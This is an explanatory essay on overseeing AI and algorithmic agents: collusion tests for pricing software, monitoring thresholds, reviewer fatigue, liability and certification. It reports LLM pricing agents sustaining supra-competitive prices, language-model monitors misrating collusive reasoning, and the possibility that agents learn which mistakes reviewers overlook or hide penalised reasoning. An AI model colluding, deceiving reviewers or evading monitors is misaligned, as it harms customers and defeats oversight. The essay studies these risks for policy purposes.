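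A program that learns by trial and error has no such rule for an expert to find. Sethi would run a copy in a simulated market, as Emilio Calvano and three other economists did in an experiment published in 2020. They had two learning programs set prices against each other over thousands of rounds, and in nearly all runs prices settled above the competitive level. The programs might have been colluding, or they might not have learned that a lower price would earn more. To find out which, the economists forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other then lowered its own prices for a period, which made the cut unprofitable, and both gradually returned to the high price.

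Deleting these programs would achieve little, because their replacements could learn the same strategy. Sethi would change the training instead. Developers could withhold rivals' past prices from a program so that it could not punish an earlier price cut, or reduce its reward whenever its behaviour resembled collusion.

Competing firms may also buy price recommendations from the same software company, which gains if its clients avoid undercutting one another. For these cases, Sethi adopts a statistical test Harrington published in 2025. An economist would check whether the average price the software's users charge rises with the share of firms using it, after allowing for changes in costs and demand. A collusive recommendation becomes more profitable as more firms use the software, because fewer rivals are left to undercut them.

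A study of German petrol stations found this pattern. Where two stations had no other competitor within a kilometre, pricing software had no effect if only one adopted it, but their average margins rose by 29% if both did. Sethi would stop such firms from buying from the same company but leave them free to use other pricing software.

This last test relies on market data rather than inspection of an algorithm, so it has some of the weaknesses that led courts to ask for evidence of communication.

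### Whether the ban would be free of errors

Sethi writes in the introduction that prohibiting these practices "generates no error costs". Sethi later describes a "relatively low risk of overdeterrence" instead, and recommends that courts presume harm but let the firm respond. The firm would have nothing to rebut if the tests never condemned a competitive program. A ban would have no error costs only if it covered every collusive program and no competitive ones.

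The claim holds only if the features that help firms collude are separate from the features that make pricing software useful. Sethi quotes Harrington in support, but in Harrington's 2018 draft the quoted passage begins with "a first cut suggests", and Harrington asks for a rigorous examination before anyone draws firmer conclusions.

The code-reading test shows why he was cautious. Sethi would have experts look for any rule that makes a firm's price depend on a rival's, and gives a price of 0.998 times the rival's as an unambiguous example. But a discount shop that wanted always to be slightly cheaper might write the same rule. Sethi argues that competing firms would have no use for such a rule because they take the market price as given, but firms do that only where there are very many sellers. Where there are few, competing firms also respond to one another, as in the example of a 5% increase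 following one of 10%. Harrington says he is not proposing to ban every program that takes account of rivals' past prices.

The price of a biology textbook on Amazon illustrates the difficulty. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times a competitor's, while the competitor's program charged 1.27059 times the first seller's price. The price rose by about 27% each time both programs had responded, until it passed $23 million. The first seller's rule is almost identical to the one Sethi calls unambiguous, and on its own it only undercuts. An expert who read just one of the programs would not have found the spiral. Neither seller is likely to have gained from it, since few people would buy a textbook at that price.

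Simulation can produce false negatives. Harrington cites research in which learning programs arrived at high prices because their estimates of demand left out what rivals charged. Neither program punished the other for cutting prices, so a simulation would not flag either one, although customers paid too much. Withholding rivals' past prices, as Sethi suggests, might make this problem more common. It would also deprive competitive programs of data that helps them estimate demand.

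The test based on adoption can flag ordinary competition as collusion. Landlords might buy pricing software sooner in cities where rents are already rising, and economists may not be able to correct for this fully. Average rents can also rise with adoption when the software advises each client independently, although Sethi expects no relationship in that case. If the software correctly tells several landlords that they have been charging too little, they can raise their rents, which lets their neighbours charge more too.

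A ban can be worthwhile despite its errors if it does less harm than tolerating the conduct. Sethi makes a good argument that tolerance has become more harmful, because software responds to price cuts so quickly that it can sustain high prices in markets where human sellers would have started undercutting one another. In the earlier example, the narrow ban wrongly covered 19 of 950 competitive programs. If their owners could rewrite the forbidden rule in an afternoon, that burden would be small compared with the benefit of stopping 30 collusive programs.

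### What must be shown for a language model

An overseer will learn little about an agent's strategy from its code if the agent runs on a large language model. Harrington warns that code inspection reveals little about deep learning, the family of methods used to build these models. The code mostly describes how to multiply long lists of numbers. Whether the retailer's agent pays a forged invoice depends on billions of values that the model acquired in training, none of which is a rule about invoices.

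Most agents do have some parts that an overseer can read, because developers surround the model with ordinary software and written instructions.

| Part of the refund agent | How to inspect it | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| A refund limit in ordinary code | Read the code | Whether it blocks refunds above the limit |
| The retailer's written instructions | Read the text | What the retailer asked for, though not whether the agent complies |
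| The language model | Run it on constructed cases | What it did in those cases |

If a retailer instructed its agent to refuse every refund until the customer threatened to sue, an inspector could condemn the instruction just by reading it. Harmless instructions are much weaker evidence that the agent behaves well, because it may have learned in training to stall customers without anyone asking it to.

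The overseer has to rely on tests to examine the model itself, and must first establish that the tested agent has the same model version, instructions, tools and information as the agent had when it acted. Harrington points out that a learning program may have changed since the suspicious conduct. An agent built on a language model can also change when a supplier replaces the model or the retailer edits a paragraph of the instructions.

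The test cases also have to cover the situations that matter. Harrington worries that a pricing program can receive more combinations of inputs than anyone could test, but suggests that varying the rivals' prices over a representative sample of demand conditions may be enough. A refund agent reads whatever customers write, so nobody can list every possible complaint, and two letters that look alike to a person may lead the agent to different decisions. Many agents also choose their words partly at random, so the overseer should run each case several times.

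Testers also need a definition of what they are looking for. Economists can precisely define punishing a rival's price cut, but it is harder to define misleading a supplier so that it excludes hard bargaining. A vague definition will cause errors even if the tests work perfectly. Experiments are needed to find out whether an agent behaves the same way in tests as in use.

### Changing one attribute

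*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) applies a similar argument to discrimination. Suppose an employer rejects a woman who suspects he would have hired a man with the same qualifications. He can deny it, and may believe his denial, because people don't always know why they made a decision. A court can't rerun his decision with a man's name on the same application.

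If an algorithm made the decision, an investigator can resubmit the application with only the applicant's sex changed and see whether the answer changes. Kleinberg and his co-authors accept that an algorithm's internal workings may be impossible to follow, but this test doesn't require following them. Investigators can therefore try it on a language model, even though reading the model's code would be useless.

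The retailer could take 1,000 refund requests that its agent refused and run each one again with a different customer name. It should also rerun them unchanged, to measure how often the agent reverses itself by chance. If 15 refusals become approvals in the unchanged runs and 75 do with a different name, about 60 of the 1,000 refusals seem to depend on the name.

Harrington observes that testing for discrimination is simpler than testing for collusion because it involves one algorithm instead of several that respond to one another. But he also describes how an algorithm can discriminate even after the forbidden attribute is removed. An algorithm that never receives an applicant's race may infer it from address, income and education. Changing the race on the form would then make no difference to the decision, even though the algorithm treated the groups differently.

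Kleinberg and his co-authors therefore want investigators to examine how developers built the algorithm, including the data they trained it on and the outcome they told it to predict. If the retailer trained a model to predict which customers its clerks used to trust, the model could learn the clerks' prejudices as well as their good judgement. An investigator might find those prejudices in the training data even if changing names one at a time revealed nothing.

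This evidence depends on records. Kleinberg and his co-authors stress that algorithms do not automatically make discrimination easier to prove, and that the law would have to require firms to keep the data and the algorithm. If the retailer has replaced the model and stored only the word "refused", the investigator knows no more about the agent's decision than about a clerk's.

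## The case that more monitoring can make oversight worse

A retailer that keeps full records of its refund agent could also flag many more of the agent's payments. Often a flag only sends a payment to a person or an agency for review, and each extra flag leaves less attention for the others. Lowering the threshold for flagging can then let more harm through as well as cost the retailer more. The arithmetic so far assumed that a flag blocks the payment, so a lower threshold always caught more harmful payments, and the only question was whether they were worth the extra false positives.

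### Banks that report everything

US law requires banks to file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering or another crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and investigators use them to decide whom to pursue. One false report named Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader. Regulators can fine a bank for missing a suspicious transaction, but they don't fine it for reporting an honest customer.

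*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how a bank responds to these incentives. A bank that monitors a transfer sees either a high signal or a low one, and a high signal means that laundering is more likely but not certain. The report form is too short to convey everything the branch knows, so the government learns only whether the bank reported. The government then decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it proves laundering in a transfer that the bank did not report.

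Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering and the bank's signal is right 80% of the time. The signal is high for 80 of the 100 illicit transfers and 180 of the 900 honest ones, so a transfer with a high signal has a 31% chance of being laundering and one with a low signal has a 3% chance. Suppose investigators do enough work to establish the truth about 200 transfers. If the bank reports only the 260 transfers with high signals, investigators can put most of their effort into those, and in the model's best case they catch about 50 of the 100 illicit ones. If the bank reports all 1,000, investigators can't use the reports to decide where to look. They still establish the truth about 200 transfers but catch only 20 illicit ones, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing.

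Whether the bank reports everything depends on the fine. Suppose each report costs it $50. A transfer with a low signal has a 2.7% chance of being laundering. If it is and the bank stays silent, the government has a 5.4% chance of finding out, so silence leads to a fine about once in 680 times. With a fine of $20,000, silence costs $29 on average, less than a report, so the bank stays silent. With a fine of $100,000, silence costs $146 on average, so the bank reports. Once the fine exceeds about $34,000, the bank reports every transfer.

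A very low fine doesn't work either, because the bank would rather pay it than monitor. If monitoring costs $10 a transfer, the fine has to be at least $5,300. As the fine rises from zero, prosecutions first increase and then fall back to where they started. The journal version, Takáts (2011), summarizes the result as "more reports can mean less information". Takáts calls this pattern the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve on which very high tax rates bring in less revenue.

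### Lower fines and a fee for each report

Takáts recommends lower fines, and a period in which banks that report well face no fines. This departs from Gary Becker's 1968 argument for very heavy penalties for criminals, because the bank is an informant and a heavier fine changes what it reports.

Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report. If monitoring cost $150 a transfer instead of $10, it would take a fine of about $37,700 to make the bank monitor, but the bank would report everything once the fine passed $34,200. No fine could make it both monitor and report selectively. With a $10 fee for each report, any fine between about $38,300 and $41,100 would do so. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole without weakening the incentive.

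His least intuitive recommendation is to lower fines when laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates harder when the harm is greater, which makes failing to report riskier for the bank even if the fine stays the same. If the harm rises by half, the highest workable fine in the example drops from $34,200 to about $22,800.

Takáts warns that technology may make the problem worse by making reports cheaper. If monitoring costs a bank $10 and a report costs $1, the bank reports everything once the fine passes about $680, but it won't monitor unless the fine is at least $2,400. Monitoring software can raise an alert for much less than $1. A vendor that had to pay for every forged invoice it missed, but nothing for false alarms, would have good reason to flag nearly every payment.

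The retailer has two options that the government in Takáts's model lacks. First, its monitor can attach a score to each alert, so that reviewers start with the most suspicious. If the bank had reported all 1,000 transfers but marked the 260 with high signals, investigators would have lost nothing. Second, the retailer can check the vendor's work, because an auditor with a log can rerun the monitor on the same payment, whereas Takáts assumes that nobody can later reproduce what the bank knew. The retailer could then penalise the vendor only for alerts that the evidence did not support, instead of charging it for every alert.

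Ranking helps only if the scores are accurate. A vendor that pays only for missed cases has the same reason to inflate scores as to send extra alerts. The retailer would have to compare the scores with outcomes. For example, about 30% of the payments with a score of 30% should turn out to be harmful. Takáts's point about incentives therefore still applies with better technology, and an overseer that penalises only false negatives should expect too many alerts.

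### What happened to the reports

Takáts finds some support for the model in US figures. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks' reports grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999. Other changes could explain the decline, including a shift in prosecutors' priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and Takáts describes the evidence as scattered.

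Italian evidence points partly the other way. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports after inspections, especially if the authorities then intervened, and that the increase was not confined to poor reports. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) examined the years after Italy told banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. It concludes that false positives probably rose but false negatives fell, although it infers the fall from a model because nobody can count the cases that banks missed. If this is right, Italy faced the usual trade-off between the two errors, and the extra reports did not reduce the amount of laundering caught.

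The number of reports has kept growing. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), US institutions filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in 2022 and 4.8 million in 2025. British firms filed 866,616 in 2024–25, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Investigators search these reports during cases more often than they open cases because of them. In 2025, only 11.7% of the investigations opened by the criminal branch of the US Internal Revenue Service began with a filing from a bank or other business, usually a suspicious activity report. But the branch searched the filings in 94% of its cases, and 88.6% of the cases it opened had at least one filing about the main suspect. Across all agencies, authorised users ran more than 63.9 million searches.

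Many filings still go unread. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) examines a different kind of report, which banks must file for every cash transaction above $10,000. Institutions filed about 167 million of them from 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's portal. The government set the $10,000 threshold in 1972. Raising it in line with inflation, to about $72,880 in 2023, would have cut filings by at least 90%.

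A report that nobody reads when it arrives can still help an investigator who searches for a name three years later. Takáts's argument is therefore much stronger against alerts than against records. The retailer can log every payment but ask a person to look at only a few.

US policy has moved towards Takáts's advice. When FinCEN (2025) published guidance on suspicious activity reports, a Treasury official promised to "de-prioritize low-value activity". FinCEN (2026) then proposed that once a bank has set up a proper programme, regulators could take certain actions only for its most serious failings. That resembles the protection from fines that Takáts wanted for banks that report well.

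### Reviewers who rarely find anything

Takáts's investigators lose information, but human reviewers also lose concentration, especially if they rarely find what they are looking for. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

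Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%.

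If clerks reviewing payments made mistakes at the same rates as Wolfe's volunteers, lowering the threshold would help the retailer at first and then hurt it. The table again covers the retailer's 100,000 payments, of which 100 are harmful, but now a person reads each flagged payment and decides whether to block it. The strict and loose settings are unchanged, and the very loose setting flags 99% of harmful payments and 10% of acceptable ones.

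| Setting | Payments flagged | Harmful payments among them | Assumed share that reviewers miss | Harmful payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 160 | 60 (38%) | 7% | 56 |
| Loose | 1,089 | 90 (8%) | 16% | 76 |
| Very loose | 10,089 | 99 (1%) | 30% | 69 |

The loose setting stops more harmful payments than the strict one because the detector flags 30 more and the reviewers miss only about 10 more. The very loose setting flags another nine, but the reviewers miss about 15 more, so more harmful payments get through than under the loose setting. The reviewers would also need about 840 hours instead of 91 to read the flagged payments, at five minutes each. Reading a payment record is not much like looking for a tool in a picture, so the point where loosening the detector starts to let more harm through could be elsewhere, or there may not be one.

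A program that reads each alert separately can apply the same criteria to the ten-thousandth alert as to the first, and can pass only the most suspicious to a person. But if the reviewing program resembles the detector, both may miss the same forged invoice. Overseers therefore need to measure which kind of reviewer misses less, as Anthropic has done for its coding agent. The low-prevalence effect remains a problem wherever a person makes the final decision.

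### Supervision that wears out the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. An agent may ask its user for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, and after enough harmless requests the user stops reading them. The user is also supposed to follow the agent's plan, tools and reasoning, but the agent produces this information faster than anyone can read it. The agent does the work that used to keep the user's skills fresh. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare emergency.

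Tiredness and lack of practice need different remedies. If the retailer asks a clerk about fewer refunds, she will probably pay more attention to each, but she will also get less practice at judging them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. For the clerk, that might mean handling every complaint herself one morning a week.

Even experts take shortcuts when they oversee agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it misses mistakes that the tests don't cover.

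Careless approval can also affect how agents behave later. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, a tired user's click counts as a success. Training may then favour plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, whether or not they are good. An agent might learn which mistakes reviewers overlook, much as models can learn to hide reasoning that developers penalise. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility. Their evidence for lasting damage to people's skills comes largely from other uses of AI and from users' own accounts. There is more direct evidence that people approve requests without reading them.

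Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives its user a document to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission in the middle of a plan. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem. An explanation can help a reviewer, but it can also be wrong or persuade her before she forms her own view.

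One of their remedies directly addresses the low-prevalence effect by having an overseer plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. If the retailer added 100 fake forged invoices to the 1,089 alerts from the loose setting, the share of alerts worth stopping would rise from 8% to 16%. The retailer would also learn how many forgeries its reviewers miss, and could give them a break when they start missing more.

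They also suggest letting software check whatever needs no judgement, grouping related actions into a single review, and saving people's attention for decisions that need it. These remedies could make human review much more reliable, but most of them work by asking people fewer questions, which supports the case against sending every doubtful action to a person.

### Costs outside the error table

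An overseer that counts only errors will miss some of the costs of monitoring. The false positive rate covers only the actions an agent attempted, so it leaves out tasks that nobody gave the agent. Suppose the retailer's clerks tire of waiting for approvals and go back to handling 10,000 complaints a year themselves, at an extra cost of $4 each. The retailer loses $40,000, yet it may record fewer false positives, because the agent attempts fewer payments that the monitor could wrongly block. The retailer would see this loss only if it tracked how much work people delegate to the agent. A more accurate monitor would reduce the loss, but a fast one would not if it still blocked too many good refunds.

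Users may also switch a safeguard off. If a third of the retailer's branches disable a monitor with 90% recall, and harmful payments are spread evenly among the branches, the monitor catches only 60% of them. A monitor with a stricter threshold and 60% recall would catch as many if every branch left it on, and would cause far fewer false positives. The retailer could prevent branches from disabling the monitor, but clerks who find the monitor unbearable can still stop using the agent.

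Keeping records also creates privacy and security risks. A refund agent's log may contain customers' names, bank details and medical reasons for returning a product. It may also contain passwords that the agent uses to reach other systems, which makes the log valuable to thieves. Many people may end up with access to these records. For example, 464 agencies can search FinCEN's database through a single tool. Customers who know that the retailer keeps every word may leave out an embarrassing detail that would have justified a refund, or may not ask for one.

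An overseer can look for tired reviewers by recording how long they spend on each decision and how often they disagree with the agent, but this creates more records. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave a request open for two minutes without reading it.

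Encryption, limits on access and early deletion all reduce the privacy risk, but early deletion also limits what an overseer can investigate. If the retailer deletes customers' messages after 30 days, it can't properly replay a decision that a customer disputes after 60 days. It could keep full logs only for large or disputed refunds, but an investigator looking for discrimination would then have no full logs of ordinary refunds to compare them with.

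## The case for stopping agents before they cause irreversible harm

A fourth view of oversight is that the threshold for stopping an agent should depend on how bad the harm could be, however hard it would be to prove. The reason is that a log lets an investigator work out what an agent did only afterwards. That is soon enough if the refund agent pays a customer twice, because the retailer can ask for the money back, but too late if an agent deletes the only copy of the retailer's customer records.

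### How severity lowers the threshold

Suppose the retailer lets an agent tidy its databases, and the agent is about to run a command that deletes a set of files. Holding the command until a technician checks it costs $50. If the files are the customer records, losing them costs $5 million. The threshold is 50 / 5,000,050, or about one in 100,000. An overseer who sees a one in 1,000 chance of harm should hold the command, because letting it run would cost $5,000 on average.

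The overseer can reasonably stop the command on evidence too weak for a court to find against anyone, because stopping it isn't an accusation. If the technician finds nothing wrong, the command can run an hour later, whereas the records can't be recovered once they are lost.

The risk of severe harm still doesn't justify holding every command. If only one deletion in a million would destroy something worth $5 million, letting an ordinary one run costs $5 on average, less than the $50 check. The odds against harm are 999,999 to one and the cost ratio is 50 to 5 million, so the required likelihood ratio is about 10. The overseer should hold a command only if something about it, such as a path that leads to the backup server, is at least ten times as common among harmful deletions as among harmless ones.

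Delay can also do irreversible harm. If thieves are copying the customer records and the agent is trying to disconnect the server, an hour's wait for a technician could cost $5 million too. The two errors would then cost the same, and the threshold would go back up to 50%.

### When the imagined harm has no limit

The formula gives absurd results if the overseer enters any harm someone can imagine. Suppose someone objects that an email from the refund agent might indirectly cause $10 trillion of damage. If holding the email costs $50, the threshold falls to one in 200 billion. Nobody can show that an email is safer than that, so the overseer would have to hold every email.

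The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this trap in a 2009 story about an unarmed mugger who promises Pascal an enormous reward for his wallet. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the exchange look worthwhile.

Imagined catastrophes can also cancel out. The email might contain a warning that would prevent an equally large disaster. With $10 trillion at stake on both sides, the threshold is 50%, and the overseer has learned nothing about the email. The overseer's decision would depend on which disasters people happened to think of.

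An overseer can limit the catastrophes it considers to those where someone can describe how the agent would cause them with the tools it has. For example, an agent that can send emails but can't access the customer database can't delete it directly. The overseer should apply the same standard to catastrophes that a delay might cause. This standard still allows for harm that has never happened before, so a retailer can protect its records even if it has never lost them.

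Nobody can tell by looking at a command whether its chance of causing irreversible harm is one in 100,000 or one in a million, so it is often more practical to hold every action of a certain type for review, such as deleting a backup. If the agent deletes 20 backups a year, checking them all costs $1,000 a year, which is worthwhile if it prevents one $5 million loss every 5,000 years.

### Penalties after the fact

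The alternative is to let the agent act and penalise its deployer if it does harm. Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treats an offence as a choice made by comparing its expected gains and costs. For someone indifferent to risk, the expected penalty is its size multiplied by the probability of paying it. Suppose a retailer would gain $100 by skipping a required check. If the authorities catch 10% of the retailers that skip it, the penalty has to exceed $1,000 to deter them. If logs raise the share caught to 80%, any penalty above $125 is enough.

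An authority could also save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. Becker notes that Britain and America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to punish criminals severely but catch few of them. He also reports that judges commonly believe the chance of conviction deters people more than the size of the punishment. In his model, this would mean that offenders like taking risks. If deployers are similar, better logs will deter them more than a proportional increase in fines.

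Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, base the fine on the harm rather than the offender's gain. In their simplest case, the best fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection. If skipping the check does $400 of harm and the authorities catch 80% of offenders, the fine should be $500. A retailer that would save $100 by skipping the check then carries it out, while one that would save $600 skips it. The second retailer should skip it, because the check would cost more than the harm it prevents. The authority can set this fine without knowing what the check costs each retailer.

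In 1986 the economist Ivan Png extended Becker's model to show how missed offenders and wrongful penalties both affect deterrence. A penalty deters a retailer only to the extent that breaking the rule makes a penalty more likely. If the authorities catch 80% of offenders but also penalise 5% of retailers that follow the rule, breaking it raises the probability of a penalty by only 75 percentage points. The penalty needed to deter a $100 gain then rises from $125 to about $133. With 10% detection, the same 5% rate of wrongful penalties would double the penalty needed, from $1,000 to $2,000. If the authorities penalised 10% of both groups, no penalty would deter anyone.

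Png's formula treats a wrongful penalty and a missed offender as equally damaging to deterrence. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) tested this in two experiments in which participants chose whether to steal from one another. Both errors weakened deterrence, but wrongful penalties weakened it more. The difference disappeared when the experimenters held the expected utility of stealing constant, so risk aversion could explain it without any resentment of injustice. The paper also mentions Henrik Lando's objection that when investigators blame the wrong firm for a fraud that did take place, the mistake doesn't reduce that firm's reason to obey the law, because it ran the same risk of being blamed whether or not it obeyed.

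Fear of wrongful penalties can also make deployers too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell explain that people who can't be sure how an authority will judge their precautions often take more than they should. A retailer might limit its agent to $10 refunds for this reason. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that safety standards set in advance can encourage useful activity, since a firm that meets them faces a smaller penalty or none. Regulating agents in advance therefore would not always reduce their use.

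A penalty deters the firm but not the agent, which has no money to lose. Firms face a similar problem with their staff. *The optimal level of corporate liability* (1997) considers firms that pay above-market wages so that employees take extra care to avoid accidents. An agent earns no wages, so the retailer has to change the agent's instructions, training or permissions. Punishing the agent directly is harder still, because a banned agent could quickly return under another name. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) points out that developers can easily copy or modify an agent, and that it can be difficult to trace coordinated behaviour to particular agents.

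### When penalties are not enough

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) sets out when a government should regulate a risk in advance instead of relying on lawsuits. The case for regulation is stronger if the firm could not pay for the harm, if it would probably escape a lawsuit, and if the regulator knows enough about the risk. The choice also depends on administrative costs.

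Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets uses an agent that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year. But the start-up can't lose more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit costs it at most $2,000 a year on average. It would refuse to spend $50,000 on a safeguard that eliminated the danger.

Governments don't have to approve every agent to address the risk that a firm can't pay for the harm its agent causes. Shavell (2005) analyses requirements that firms hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. American law already imposes such requirements in areas like driving and hazardous waste. An insurer that can observe how carefully a firm uses its agent can charge careless firms more. If the insurer can't observe this, insurance may make the firm less careful.

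If a firm often escapes lawsuits, courts can in principle make it pay more when it loses. Under the usual rule, given in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), damages equal the harm divided by the probability that the firm has to pay. If that probability were one in ten, the start-up would owe $5 billion, even further beyond its means. Hylton and Miceli (2004) add that the rule doesn't carry over simply to civil damages, because larger awards also affect how many people sue.

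A regulator usually knows less than a retailer about what the retailer's agent does, so a rule that suits most firms will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Waiting for harm also costs less to administer. If one deployer in 10,000 causes harm in a year, investigating its logs for $200,000 costs much less than inspecting all 10,000 at $5,000 each, a total of $50 million. Shavell (2012) observes that a court that judges only the firms that caused harm can examine each one in more detail. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) concludes that it is generally best to use both.

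The conditions point in different directions for different agents.

| Agent | Could the deployer pay? | Would the victims sue? | Would a regulator know enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large retailer's refund agent | Yes | Some would, but many wrongly refused refunds are too small | Less than the retailer |
| A small firm's agent that controls chemical equipment | Not after an explosion | Yes, but the firm would be bankrupt | Often, because similar plants have similar hazards |
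| A petrol company's pricing agent | Usually | Rarely, because each driver loses little and can't prove collusion | Only if a test can tell collusion from competition |

Penalties should therefore be enough for most of the refund agent's mistakes, but the chemical firm's agent needs limits set in advance. The pricing agent is a harder case because its firm can pay a penalty but will probably never have to.

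### What drug approval costs

Drug regulators have decades of experience with approving products before they are sold. From 1938, American companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data, and each request restarted the 60 days. She was still asking when doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States.

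In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked and to wait for FDA approval before selling them. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what this cost. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many they would have introduced without the law, and attributed nearly all of the fall to it. He thought the law saved patients little money on useless drugs, because doctors had already been quick to abandon those. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drugs.

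Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, perhaps because researchers had already made the easier discoveries. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Much, but not all, of the American decline would therefore probably have happened without the stricter rules.

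Doctors also seem to have been slower to abandon useless drugs than Peltzman thought. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962, it judged roughly 1,000 of them ineffective. Peltzman's method inferred a drug's value from the demand for it, which works badly if patients who would have recovered anyway credit the drug.

The 1962 law probably delayed some good drugs, but regulators hear much less about these false positives than about false negatives, where they approve a harmful drug. Victims of a harmful drug and their doctors can name it, whereas patients who die waiting for a good one die of a disease they already had, and their families may never learn that a treatment existed. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that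 criticised approvals were too frequent to count.

The pressure on the FDA changed when patients knew about the treatments they were missing. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created quicker routes to approval.

An agent's overseer is likely to have the same bias. The retailer's managers will remember the database that an agent deleted, but not the hundreds of harmless commands that waited for a technician. The overseer can correct for this more easily than the FDA could, because it can record every command it holds and count how many turned out to be harmless.

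### Certifying agents that set prices

Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, propose something like drug approval for agents that make market decisions, which would go further than current rules on releasing models. A firm would have to show through tests that its agent prices competitively before deploying it. They argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain and courts find it hard to verify, not because it is harmless. If agents can sustain it easily, treating them like people is "regulatory abdication, not neutrality".

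In the main experiments, two copies of a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make, and prices started within five cents of the competitive level. The researchers measured collusion by "profit gain", which is 0 if the firms earn competitive profits and 1 if they earn monopoly profits. They also tried some of the instructions on GPT-5.4, a more capable model from OpenAI.

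| Condition | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | 0 |
| Monopoly benchmark | $1.93 | 1 |
| DeepSeek, told to maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Also told that the government monitors its behaviour and thoughts | $1.57 | 0.28 |
| Also fined by another copy of the model | $1.64 | 0.39 |
| Also told to avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, told to maximise profit | $1.55 | 0.20 |
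| GPT-5.4, also told to avoid collusion | $1.47 | 0.00 |

The DeepSeek agents raised prices without being told to collude, and adding random noise to demand did not stop them. Fines made little difference. *Institutional AI* (2026) reported better results from outside enforcement in markets where agents chose how much to produce, though those agents' profits also stayed above the competitive level.

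The evidence that agents collude even when told not to is much weaker. Telling DeepSeek not to collude raised its average price to $1.90, but the firms earned less than before. Riemer and colleagues attribute this to irrational pricing. The profit gain of 0.19 has a margin of error of 0.28, so it could be zero. With GPT-5.4, the same instruction brought prices down to the competitive level. Adding a third firm cut DeepSeek's profit gain under the basic instruction from 0.44 to 0.15.

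The researchers also changed the agents' behaviour without changing their instructions, by adding numbers to the model's internal states as it reasoned. Depending on the direction of the change, the profit gain fell to 0.01 or rose to 0.78. They then had seven language models rate the likelihood of collusion from the agents' reasoning. Six gave the most collusive agents a lower score than the most competitive ones, and the seventh scored them about the same. Riemer and colleagues conclude that certification has to rely on behaviour. The scores do suggest that the reasoning changed, even though the ratings were wrong about which agents were colluding.

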